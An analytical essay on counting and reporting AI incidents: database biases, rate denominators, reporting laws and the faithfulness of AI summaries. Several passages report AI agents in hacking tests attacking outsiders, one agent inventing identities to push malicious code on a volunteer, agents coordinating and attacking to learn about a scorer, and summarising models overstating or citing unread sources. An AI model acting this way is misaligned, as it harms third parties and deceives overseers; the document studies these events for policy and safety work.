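By mid-2026 the AI Incident Database listed 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Much of the gap probably comes from the two databases' different methods. The OECD's description of its monitor puts the daily output at around 10 incidents and hazards in one place and at an average of 30 in another.

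Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a database as a series of filters. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, record it and tell somebody. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition of an incident. Differences at each filter compound. Suppose one kind of harm has a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters, and another has a 50% chance. About 53% of the first kind would reach the database, compared with 1.6% of the second. If both kinds were equally common, the first would appear in the database about 34 times as often.

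A fatal crash involving a self-driving car easily attracts news coverage, but a credit-scoring system that unfairly rejects people in certain districts may never reach a newspaper. Which incidents are recorded also depends on who submits reports. Agarwal and Nene found that by May 2024 four named people had submitted about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, and that its most common sources were American and British news outlets. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that such databases depend on volunteers and irregular donations.

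Other industries have measured how much their reporting systems miss. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. An analyst can use a figure like that to adjust the total for unreported collisions. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI incidents in general.

Even the events that enter a database may be hard to find or wrongly labelled. When Ledford looked for incidents affecting American workers, the OECD's monitor returned 600 for January 2023 to August 2024. It had marked 35% of them as future threats, so a politician who cited "600 incidents" would have included many harms that had not happened. The AI Incident Database had no filter for workers, so Ledford searched it with terms such as "hiring" and "workplace". This returned more than 120 incidents, but after reading them Ledford judged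 that only 57 concerned harm to workers. The entertainment industry may also be overrepresented, because Hollywood strikes attracted heavy coverage.

The software the OECD used before November 2024 assigned the right type of harm to 57% of test examples and the right severity to 76%, according to the OECD's *Event Registry data*. It was much better at detecting incidents, and 89% of the examples it flagged really were incidents.

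That last figure is a poor guide to the monitor's accuracy on real news, because 245 of the 339 test examples were incidents. Incidents are much rarer in real news, where the OECD now finds about 10 incidents or hazards among every 1,000 events involving AI. If the software caught nine of those ten and wrongly flagged 2% of the other 990, it would raise about 20 false alarms, and fewer than a third of the flagged events would be genuine. The OECD's description of the current method lists more checks but gives no comparable scores.

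### Overcounting and the lower bound

Mengesha and colleagues tested what a rising count can mean. They looked for conversations in which an AI chatbot encouraged an American user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They counted entries in the OECD's monitor, removed duplicates and general articles about the danger, and then estimated the true scale from surveys, web traffic and OpenAI's published figures about ChatGPT.

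| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases behind those entries | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share of conversations with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

The raw count rose nearly tenfold, but the estimated number of harmful conversations rose by only about two-thirds, and the share of conversations that went wrong fell by almost half. A politician who saw only the first row might conclude that chatbots were becoming much more dangerous, although the average conversation had probably become safer. Total harm still increased because many more people were using chatbots.

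These estimates are rough. OpenAI's figures on harmful responses came from conversations it described as challenging, and Mengesha and colleagues applied them to all such conversations on all chatbots, so the 60% may be too high. If the errors were similar in both years, the trend is more reliable than the level. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues gave about 59% of the weight to the conclusion that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen, 10% to the conclusion that both had grown, and 32% to "unclassifiable".

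Mengesha and colleagues still think that databases provide a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so many incidents never reach them. Whether this works depends on two opposing errors. If N is the true number of cases, c the share that reaches the database and d the average number of entries for each case that does, the count is

N × c × d.

The count is a lower bound only if c × d is less than 1. In the chatbot example, 77 entries, including the general articles, represented three individual cases, so d was about 26. The count would then be a lower bound if fewer than about 4% of cases reached the database, which is very likely for private conversations. It might not be a lower bound for a rare event that every newspaper covers, such as an AI agent attacking a well-known company, unless companies keep many similar events secret.

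A lower bound on the number of incidents can show that a type of harm is real, not hypothetical, but it can't show that one company is more dangerous than another or that last year's law worked. Atherton and McGregor similarly warn researchers not to present counts as safety rates without a defensible estimate of exposure.

### One in 23,500 and 80%

Even when someone knows the denominator, they have to choose the right one. Anthropic's July figure was six attacks in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. In September the company reported that Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of replications of the situation behind one of these attacks. Both figures can be right because they answer different questions. In general,

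P(attack) = P(situation) × P(attack, given the situation).

The situation here was a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within its permitted scope. Suppose for simplicity that all the models in the July search would have attacked in 80% of such situations. A rate of one attack in 23,500 runs would then mean that the situation came up in about one run in 18,800. The overall attack rate can therefore be low even if the models usually attack in that situation.

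| Figure | Question it answers | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 141,006 runs | How often did tests with possible internet access end in an attack on outsiders? | What would a model do if the situation occurred again? |
| About 80% of replications | How does Mythos 5 behave in this situation? | How often does the situation occur? |
| About 30% of replications | Do two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, behave better? | Would they behave the same way on the real internet? |
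| 7 runs in about 481 million transcripts | How many serious cases did Anthropic's widest search find? | How often do attacks happen when they are possible? |

Adding millions of runs in which an attack was impossible lowers the incident rate without making anyone safer. The rate in the last row, about one in 69 million, sounds far more reassuring than one in 23,500, but the wider search included many transcripts from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. Fewer than 2% of all the transcripts showed signs of internet access that needed a closer look.

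A company deciding whether to keep running its tests needs the overall rate of one in 23,500. At that rate, a million similar runs would produce about 43 attacks. A company deciding whether to give Mythos 5 a difficult task with an open internet connection should pay more attention to the 80%. The formula also helps companies choose a fix. Sealing the test environments makes the situation rarer, while better training makes the model less likely to attack when the situation occurs. On the simplified assumption above, replacing the models with ones that attack 30% of the time would lower the overall rate to about one in 63,000, and halving the frequency of the situation would lower it to one in 47,000.

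Both main figures are imprecise. The July search missed a seventh run, and four of the six it found attacked the same target, so the six are weaker evidence than six independent attacks would be. The 80% comes from a simulation, and Anthropic is cautious about applying such results to the real internet. In the simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

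### Ten runs or a "hacking spree"

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a much smaller denominator, 122 runs of a single hacking challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* confirms that AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs, and that AISI counted 19 such actions. The report gives the number of runs for the two models involved, and subtraction gives the rest of the table.

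| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

The overall rate of 8% combines 21% for Mythos 5, 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the others. Even these rates are hard to generalise from, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI wrote that the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. Most seriously, the agent invented several identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

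News outlets gave their readers very different first impressions of these events:

- **Engadget:** Moon (2026) used the headline *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*, followed by the words "when tested by the UK's AI research institute".
- **Scientific American:** *AI agents went rogue again* was the start of the headline, which went on to promise "a heap of deception".
- **Civil Service World:** *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* was the most restrained of the three.

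The Engadget headline gives the two companies equal weight, although 17 of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's model. The word "spree" has some basis, since one agent spent days trying to trick people, but the headline suggests a string of successful break-ins. Scientific American gave the number of runs in its article and explained that the agents had not broken out of their test environment. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) gave the 19 actions and quoted OpenAI's point that the tests had "reduced safeguards". Civil Service World gave the 10 runs out of 122 but referred to "the 28 July challenge", although the activity began on July 25 and AISI discovered it on July 28.

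AISI's 8% and Anthropic's one in 23,500 both come from tests of hacking ability, but comparing them would be a mistake. AISI repeated one hard challenge with internet access deliberately left open, and errors in its instructions sometimes made the challenge look impossible. Anthropic searched a much more varied set of tests. The nearly two-thousandfold difference is therefore almost no evidence of which organisation was more careful.

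A database following Atherton and McGregor's rules could count AISI's 19 actions as one incident if it treated them as a connected series by the same system. Under the same rules, the attack on the software project would probably count as a near miss because the volunteer refused. "One incident", "10 runs" and "19 actions" could therefore all accurately describe the same three days.

### What companies have to report

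Governments could improve these counts by requiring companies to report incidents. The laws differ in how much detail they require. The EU's AI Act covers both "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring, and the most powerful general-purpose models. Developers of those general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code of practice that specifies what a report should include. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to the few companies that develop the most advanced models.

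| Rules | Deadline | Required contents | What others receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually 15 days, but less for deaths or serious disruption of infrastructure | The incident, followed by an investigation and corrective action | No duty to combine or publish reports |
| EU code of practice, most powerful models | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm | The chain of events, the harm, the model's role, the response and what is known about causes | No duty to combine or publish reports |
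| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The date, why the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short statement | A yearly anonymised summary for legislators |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | 72 hours | Similar to California's | No duty to publish individual reports |

The EU code comes closest to requiring an explanation. A company following it has to describe how the incident developed and what is known about its causes, while a company in California can meet the requirement with a date, some brief answers and a few sentences. But EU officials, not legislators, receive the fuller reports. Mengesha and colleagues note that reports under different parts of the AI Act go to different authorities, and that the Act's definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would consider serious.

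California's definition is even narrower. Most of its categories require death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into another company's database without injuring anyone may fall outside all of these categories. Covino and colleagues similarly think the attack on Hugging Face was probably below the threshold.

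California's form has no field for the number of runs or users. Legislators who receive the yearly summary may therefore learn that incidents have doubled, but not whether AI use has doubled too. The anonymised totals will also omit the details legislators would need to distinguish a sealed test that leaked from a model that ignored a clear prohibition.

Stricter rules would not necessarily solve the problem. Wei and Heim point out that a single reporting system rarely serves both learning and punishment well, because companies that fear a fine have a reason to volunteer less information. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes, as in American aviation, where pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff have their own voluntary channels.

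### How one case can change policy

Incident counts accumulate slowly, but a single dramatic event can put a problem on the agenda in a day. The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls such events "focusing events". They are sudden and fairly rare, they cause harm or reveal that greater harm is possible, and the public and policymakers learn of them at about the same time. In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland compared American responses to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that events mattered most when organised groups were ready to use them. A community of scientists and engineers pressed for better earthquake policy, while no equally organised community did so for hurricanes.

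Congress had argued about oil spill laws for more than a decade before the famous Exxon Valdez spill of 1989, and it passed one within 17 months afterward. The accident gave supporters of existing proposals a chance to get them passed. If AI incidents have the same effect, the law that follows may depend as much on which proposals were already available as on what caused the incident.

The incidents of July 2026 fit most of Birkland's definition, but the companies learned of them before the public and policymakers did. Anthropic knew of its first three incidents six days before it published its account. The company responsible for an AI incident can often keep it private for that long while writing the first description of it, which would be impossible with an earthquake. The words it chooses and the causes it names early on therefore have unusual influence.

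*Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) reports experiments with staff of the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development. The staff made different choices depending on whether the same outcomes were presented as gains or losses. They also interpreted data less accurately when it conflicted with their political views. Discussing the problem with colleagues seemed to reduce some of these biases.

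None of these experiments involved AI incidents, but they make it plausible that an official would react differently to "one run in 23,500" and "80% of replications", and that officials who already favour strict regulation would find the second figure more persuasive. A test with real officials could show the first figure to one group, the second to another and both to a third, then ask all of them to choose between better test environments, more training for models and a pause in testing.

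### Influence shown and influence assumed

The clearest evidence that the 2026 incidents changed decisions comes from organisations that ran tests. Anthropic said at the time that OpenAI's disclosure led it to stop its cybersecurity tests and search its old transcripts. AISI said that because of its own incident it was adding finer controls on internet access, live monitoring, and checks that its challenges can be solved in the intended way. Both organisations had access to the record. AISI's fixes also deal more with its own tests than with the models, which would surprise someone who had read only about a "hacking spree".

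The evidence about legislators is weaker. Six members of the House proposed compulsory security audits within days of OpenAI's first post, which suggests that the attack prompted them to act. But a bill that appears so quickly may already have existed in draft, so the timing does not show that the attack gave them the idea. They could not yet have known that about 700 agents had taken part, or that many had attacked to learn about the scorer. An audit might still find an unsealed test environment, but it would be less likely to find an impossible exercise unless the auditors knew to look for one.

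The later inquiries by Senator Hawley and Representative Casar's office were better informed, and both objected that OpenAI had withheld evidence. These inquiries show that the incidents affected which questions legislators asked, but not that the incidents changed any law.

Companies also use the incidents in policy arguments. Anthropic gave the difficulty of predicting such behaviour in tests as one reason for supporting a coordinated slowdown in the development of the most advanced AI. The incidents may well support that argument, but Anthropic chose which conclusion to draw. Someone else could use the same evidence to argue for stricter rules on testing without a slowdown.

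The influence of incident databases on policy is still mostly a goal. When the OECD launched its monitor, it said the monitor would provide evidence "to support policy and regulatory decisions about AI". Mengesha and colleagues surveyed 44 people who work on AI risks, most of whom had already agreed to be interviewed about the project, and 95% said they would use trend estimates like theirs if the methods were sound. This is evidence of demand for such estimates, but it does not identify a decision that a count changed.

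Researchers have also counted responses to incidents, but their sources limit what they can conclude. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) chose one news article for each of 9,705 entries from the three repositories and used a language model to extract and classify the responses it reported. They had to add categories for lawsuits, regulation, restrictions, financial penalties and denials, and at least three-quarters of the classified entries in each repository contained one of these responses. This shows that journalists often report such responses, but Popchanovska and colleagues did not check whether anyone carried them out or whether they worked. An article published in the first week after an incident also cannot cover later responses, such as a law passed the following year.

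Media attention may itself influence policy. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* groups coverage into 14 themes and finds that some gained a larger share of attention, some lost share, and others came and went. Legislators who respond to the news may follow these shifts even if the underlying harms stay the same. To separate the effect of coverage from the effect of harm, researchers would need to compare the timing of hearings and bills with both the amount of coverage and an independent measure of harm, such as Mengesha and colleagues' estimates for chatbots.

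## How faithful are summaries written by AI?

An OpenAI model writes the titles and summaries in the OECD's incident monitor, and a legislator's assistant can have a chatbot condense an 80-page investigation in under a minute. Researchers have mostly tested the faithfulness of AI summaries on scientific papers and news, so the error rates they report are a rough guide to how accurately AI summarizes incident reports.

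### Checking one claim at a time

The usual test has three steps. A person or an AI model splits the summary into small claims, compares each one with the source, and works out the share that the source supports:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims in the summary.

"The bridge closed on Monday after a fire" contains three claims: that the bridge closed, that it closed on Monday, and that there had been a fire. If the source gives Tuesday, the sentence scores two out of three, and the checker can identify the mistake.

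Error rates depend heavily on the unit. If each claim has an independent chance p of being wrong, the chance that a summary with n claims contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each summary contains ten claims and 5% of claims are wrong, about 40% of summaries contain an error. The same set of summaries can therefore be described as "5% wrong" when counting claims or "40% wrong" when counting summaries.

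A yes-or-no check on each claim works well for names and dates. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) point out in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* that it works badly for conclusions. Every document cited for a conclusion may support it in some respect and still contain evidence that limits it.

### A perfect score that misleads

Here is an invented incident report in four sentences:

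1. On Monday, an AI agent at a museum deleted 300 catalogue entries.
2. The previous Friday, a curator had given the agent permission to delete entries, as the supplier's manual instructed.
3. A preliminary review attributed the loss to this permission.
4. The reviewers had not yet read the agent's logs, which may show why it chose those entries.

An AI model might summarise it like this: "A curator gave an AI agent permission to delete catalogue entries. The agent deleted 300 of them. A review attributed the loss to the permission."

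The source supports all three sentences, so the summary scores 100%. But a reader will probably still blame the curator. The summary omits the manual, which told the curator to grant the permission, and the unread logs, which might reveal a different cause. It also begins with the curator, while the report begins with the agent. Finally, it drops the word "preliminary", which a strict checker can't object to because a preliminary review is still a review.

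Some researchers also measure coverage, the share of the source's claims that reach the summary. Coverage would show that a summary left something out, but a simple count gives every fact the same weight. Adding "on Monday" would raise the score as much as mentioning the manual, though only the manual changes whom a reader is likely to blame.

### Broad claims from narrow studies

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) is the largest test of whether AI summaries overgeneralise. It covers 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 were based on 200 abstracts from science and medical journals, and 600 were based on 100 full medical articles.

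Peters and Chin-Yee counted a claim as broad if it described a whole category without a quantity (such as "parental warmth is protective"), stated a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. They counted a model as overgeneralising if its summary contained a broad claim and the original did not. They did not judge whether the conclusions were true.

In one case, researchers found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 left out the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and wrote that the drug "is an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

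Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad claim. The table shows the share of summaries of those abstracts that contained one, for each type of user request.

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 89% | 93% |

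The paper's main result, after subtracting the 20% of originals that made broad claims, is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases. Summaries by Anthropic's models did not differ significantly from the originals.

Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking for accuracy made most models worse, and nearly doubled the odds of a broad claim across the models tested this way. They suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, just as telling people not to think of something can bring it to mind, but they did not test this. Setting the models' "temperature", which controls how random their wording is, to zero was more effective. It cut the odds of a broad claim by 76% compared with a common higher setting.

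Peters and Chin-Yee defined overgeneralisation strictly. They counted a change from "did not result in" to "does not increase", even though many readers would draw the same conclusion from both. But tense can matter a lot in incident reports, because the present tense can make a single event sound like a habit.

*Generics in science communication* (2026) offers one possible reason for the broad summaries. It compared how laypeople, scientists and two leading AI models interpreted statements about whole categories, and concluded that models may read them more broadly than their authors intended. This could explain why models exaggerate claims that were already loosely worded, but not why they turned a 26-week result into a general one.

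### Are people more careful?

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI and human summaries of the same 100 medical articles. The human summaries came from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarise research for doctors. The human summaries did not contain broad claims significantly more often than the articles themselves. The odds of containing a broad claim were 4.85 times as high for the AI summaries as for the human ones (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

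Peters and Chin-Yee wrote that AI summaries were "nearly five times more likely" than human ones to overgeneralise, but their figure of 4.85 is an odds ratio, and the difference in frequency is smaller. If 20% of the human summaries contained a broad claim, for example, the odds would be 1 to 4, and multiplying them by 4.85 would give a share of about 55% for AI, which is less than three times as high. Singha Roy and colleagues repeated the phrase without the odds ratio, which shows that human researchers can also drop a qualification.

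The comparison has other limits. It covered GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek but none of the Claude models, which had done best on the abstracts. The human writers were experts addressing other experts, and a university press office trying to attract attention might have done much worse. Peters and Chin-Yee also cite an earlier study of clinical texts in which AI summaries were preferred to human ones for completeness and correctness. Both results can be true, because a summary may include all the important findings and still state them too broadly.

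### Tone and position

A summary can also change the tone of its source. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. Another model labelled each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from the original's in 21.86% of cases.

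Less than 1% of the news summaries for every model were outright reversals. Most changes were into or out of neutral, with 7 to 9% of news interviews going from neutral to negative and 9 to 13% from negative to neutral. An AI summary might therefore make an incident seem more or less alarming than the original did. Some of the apparent changes may be labelling errors, since mislabelling either text would usually register as a difference.

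Alessa and colleagues tested for position bias by splitting each source into thirds and calculating how similar the summary was to each part. They counted a summary as biased if it was more similar to the beginning than to the middle by over 0.05, on a scale where identical texts score 1. This happened in 5.94% of cases. Journalists often put the main point first, so favouring the opening may have been appropriate in some of these summaries. It is less appropriate for an investigation report that leaves its limitations until later.

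One of the more successful remedies was to have the model summarise the beginning, middle and end separately, with about a third of the length for each, and then join the results.

The four models, GPT-3.5-turbo and three small open models, were already old in 2025. Position effects also vary a great deal. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews work showing that some models give more weight to the beginning of a text and others to the end, and that the effect can become marginal in practical search systems.

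When a model summarises several documents, their order can also matter. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes an experiment in which Olabisi and Agrawal grouped tweets by dialect, and the summaries could favour whichever group came first. Someone who gives a model OpenAI's account of the July attack followed by Hugging Face's might want to request a second summary with the order reversed.

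### When assistants answer questions about the news

Many people get AI summaries only by asking an assistant a question, which it answers by finding sources and condensing them. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested such answers in mid-2025. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer, according to DW (2025).

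The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. The most common kind, found in 31% of answers, concerned sources, such as citing a page that did not support the claim or giving no source. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20% of answers and missing context in 14%. Google's Gemini raised the average, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 30 to 37% for the other assistants.

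Several kinds of error would be serious in an account of an incident:

- **Invented causes:** Copilot wrote about Elon Musk's departure as a presidential adviser in a way that wrongly implied that a controversy over an alleged Nazi salute had caused it.
- **Altered quotations:** Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them. Perplexity turned a union leader's "savage pay cuts" into "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks.
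- **Mixed dates:** Assistants combined articles from different stages of a story. Asked how many people had died in an earthquake in Myanmar, they gave answers with significant issues 47% of the time, even leaving aside problems with sources.

An AI assistant that confuses dates could easily combine OpenAI's July explanation of why its agents acted as they did with the agent count OpenAI disclosed in August, producing an account the company never gave.

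The journalists did not rate human reporters' stories in the same way, so the 45% figure can't show whether assistants are less reliable than reporters. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, because assistants may draw readers away from their sites. But the report's examples are specific enough for readers to check.

This was the second round of the research, after a smaller BBC study. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, but in July 2026 it was still citing the same figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, 10% of respondents to an international survey were using chatbots for news.

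A different test in 2026 gave more encouraging results. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, asked chatbots about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked them, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. Rejecting a well-known falsehood is a different skill from accurately summarising a true but complicated document, so a chatbot could pass this test and still summarise an incident badly.

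### What the systems of 2026 still get wrong

Newer models have since replaced all those in these 2025 studies. Singha Roy and colleagues tested more recent ones in 2026, including OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna and Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini Deep Research. The systems answered research questions by searching for documents and writing long reports with citations.

Singha Roy and colleagues looked for "smoothing", in which a report's conclusion has some support but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows. One system wrote that a technique "fundamentally resolves" a problem with uneven data, when the sources showed only that it could reduce the problem.

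Their method goes further than an ordinary claim check. An AI model first extracts the report's main conclusions. One agent then searches the cited documents for evidence that supports each conclusion, and a "skeptic" agent searches for evidence that contradicts or limits it. Models group the evidence by topic, and an AI judge then scores each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (a fundamentally misleading claim). A score of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially overstated.

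Across four sets of questions, the judge gave such scores to 23–32% of conclusions from the two OpenAI models, 45–60% from the two Anthropic models, and 85–93% from Gemini. In Peters and Chin-Yee's test, Anthropic's models had stayed closest to the source. The two tests used different tasks and measures, so this doesn't prove that the companies' ranking has changed, but it is a reason not to choose a model based on an old ranking.

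The systems often cited documents they hadn't opened. On one set of questions, Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited and Sonnet 5 only 2%. For the rest, they relied on search results, which in Luna's case were usually extracts of a few hundred characters. A system that works this way could cite a long investigation report without reading the page that explains the report's limits.

Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full text of the documents the models had cited, to see whether reading them would help. They also tried adding instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The table shows the share of conclusions that remained materially overstated.

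| What the model worked with | GPT 5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

The combination more than halved the problem for both models. An instruction to be careful is of limited use if the model's input leaves out the qualifications it is supposed to keep. These instructions were also more specific than the "no inaccuracies" request that backfired in 2025, but the models had changed too, so the two experiments can't show which difference mattered.

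The figures probably overstate the risk for a plain summary of one incident report. Singha Roy and colleagues chose questions that required several sources and counted only conclusions, which are easier to exaggerate than dates or names. Questions that asked which of two approaches was better produced more smoothing, perhaps because they prompted the model to favor one. A question such as "Was the company or the model at fault?" also asks for a choice between two options.

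### Which errors have shrunk?

The best evidence of improvement comes from the BBC, which rated answers in both rounds of the news study, about six months apart. The share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. Missing context fell from 22% to 13%, and confusion of opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%. The comparison may understate the progress, because the first round used paid versions of some assistants and the second used free ones.

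The share of answers with accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, the 95% confidence interval for that change runs from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of about one, so the change could be due to chance. ChatGPT and Perplexity did not become more accurate.

Completely misleading conclusions were rare by 2026. On every set of questions, the judge gave the worst score to fewer than 2% of each commercial system's conclusions. Nobody applied the same test to the 2025 models, so it is unclear how much of this is progress.

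Overconfidence has been harder to remove. Assistants declined to answer 3% of questions in the first BBC round and 0.5% in the wider second round. But the journalists complained that assistants filled gaps with explanation when they should have written that nobody knew. The EBU cites OpenAI research that attributes such overconfidence to training and tests that reward a lucky guess more than an admission of uncertainty. The hedges that disappeared quickly when a model retold a text many times can also disappear in a single summary.

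*Not too long do read* (2025) examines AI summaries that reduce a scientific paper to a line or two. It reports inconsistencies between the summaries and the papers, and finds that the summaries can be harder to read than the abstracts they replace. It recommends that people check the summaries after the AI writes them.

### Can another model catch the mistakes?

Checking every summary by hand would take up much of the time saved, so developers increasingly use a second model to do it. Singha Roy and colleagues compared their AI judge with two people who scored the same 73 conclusions. The judge's score matched one person's exactly 56% of the time and was within one point 93% of the time. The two people's scores matched exactly 58% of the time, so the judge agreed with a person nearly as often as another person did.

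The judge was less reliable when it flagged a conclusion as materially overstated. The same person agreed with only 62% of those judgments. The judge flagged 61% of Sonnet 5's conclusions, so if the same agreement rate held, a person would confirm the problem in about 38% of all Sonnet 5's conclusions, plus any that the judge had missed. The true rate is therefore uncertain, though still high.

Luna and Sonnet 5 improved their reports when they revised them using the evidence that the checking system collected. On a separate 100-point marking scheme written by experts, Luna's score rose by 4.4 points and Sonnet 5's by 12. Revising without any evidence added about one point or less.

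AI judges are much less dependable when they have to choose the better of two summaries. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When they had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent. Choosing at random would reverse it in 50%. Some pairs may have contained summaries of almost equal quality, where a reversal does little harm, but anyone who runs the comparison in only one order won't detect the reversals.

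A skeptic agent would do better on the museum summary than an ordinary claim check. If it searched the report for anything that limited the review's conclusion, it should find the unread logs. It might still miss the manual, because the manual does not contradict or weaken any sentence in the summary. The manual matters only because readers will want to know whether the curator did anything wrong.

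## What happens when AI summarises incidents involving AI?

An incident involving AI agents can leave a record so large that only other AI agents can read all of it. The people who write the first account then work partly from AI summaries, and any mistake in those summaries can pass into every later account. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes Hugging Face's warning that AI agents increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret".

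### Too much for people to read

OpenAI's copy of the agents' message board contained about 20 million files and folders. Wijk and colleagues worked with the 1.2 million entries that began with the agents' usual prefix. Nearly nine-tenths of these were fragments of files that agents had split up in order to post, so software had to sort and reassemble the entries before anyone could count the roughly 70,000 messages and files.

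The transcripts were a bigger problem because many of them were millions of tokens long. Tokens are the fragments of words that language models process. If the average transcript was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million English words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read a single transcript and about 65 years of full-time work to read all 1,300. By their last visit, the investigators could process up to 400 million tokens a minute with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, it could process all the transcripts once in under seven minutes.

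OpenAI provided roughly $400,000 worth of model time, or about $300 per transcript. Wijk and colleagues considered a similar investigation without AI "completely infeasible" in the six days they had.

An AI model searched the full set of transcripts twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to warn a human. It went through every transcript section by section, listed the relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, and wrote up its conclusions. AI had therefore condensed many of the findings twice before a person saw them.

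These write-ups were also too long to read, and they often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the twelve searches, including one on the agents' large joint projects.

### Checking the AI's work

Wijk and colleagues could check some of the AI's work against known answers. The transcripts showed roughly when each run started and ended but not when the agent took each action. With help from AI agents, they estimated the missing times from moments when the agent in the transcript had happened to see the current time. They then hid known times one by one and compared each with its estimate. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates for these were right to within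 a few minutes.

The worst estimate was about nine hours off. Known times also tend to cluster, so the test is a poor guide to errors in long stretches of a transcript that have no known times. Still, the investigators knew how large the errors usually were and where to expect the worst ones.

They could also check whether they had the right transcripts. An AI agent took 100 random messages from the board and searched the full set of transcripts for their authors. It found an author for 99, though a few matches were only likely. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set had produced "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 94.6% to nearly 100%.

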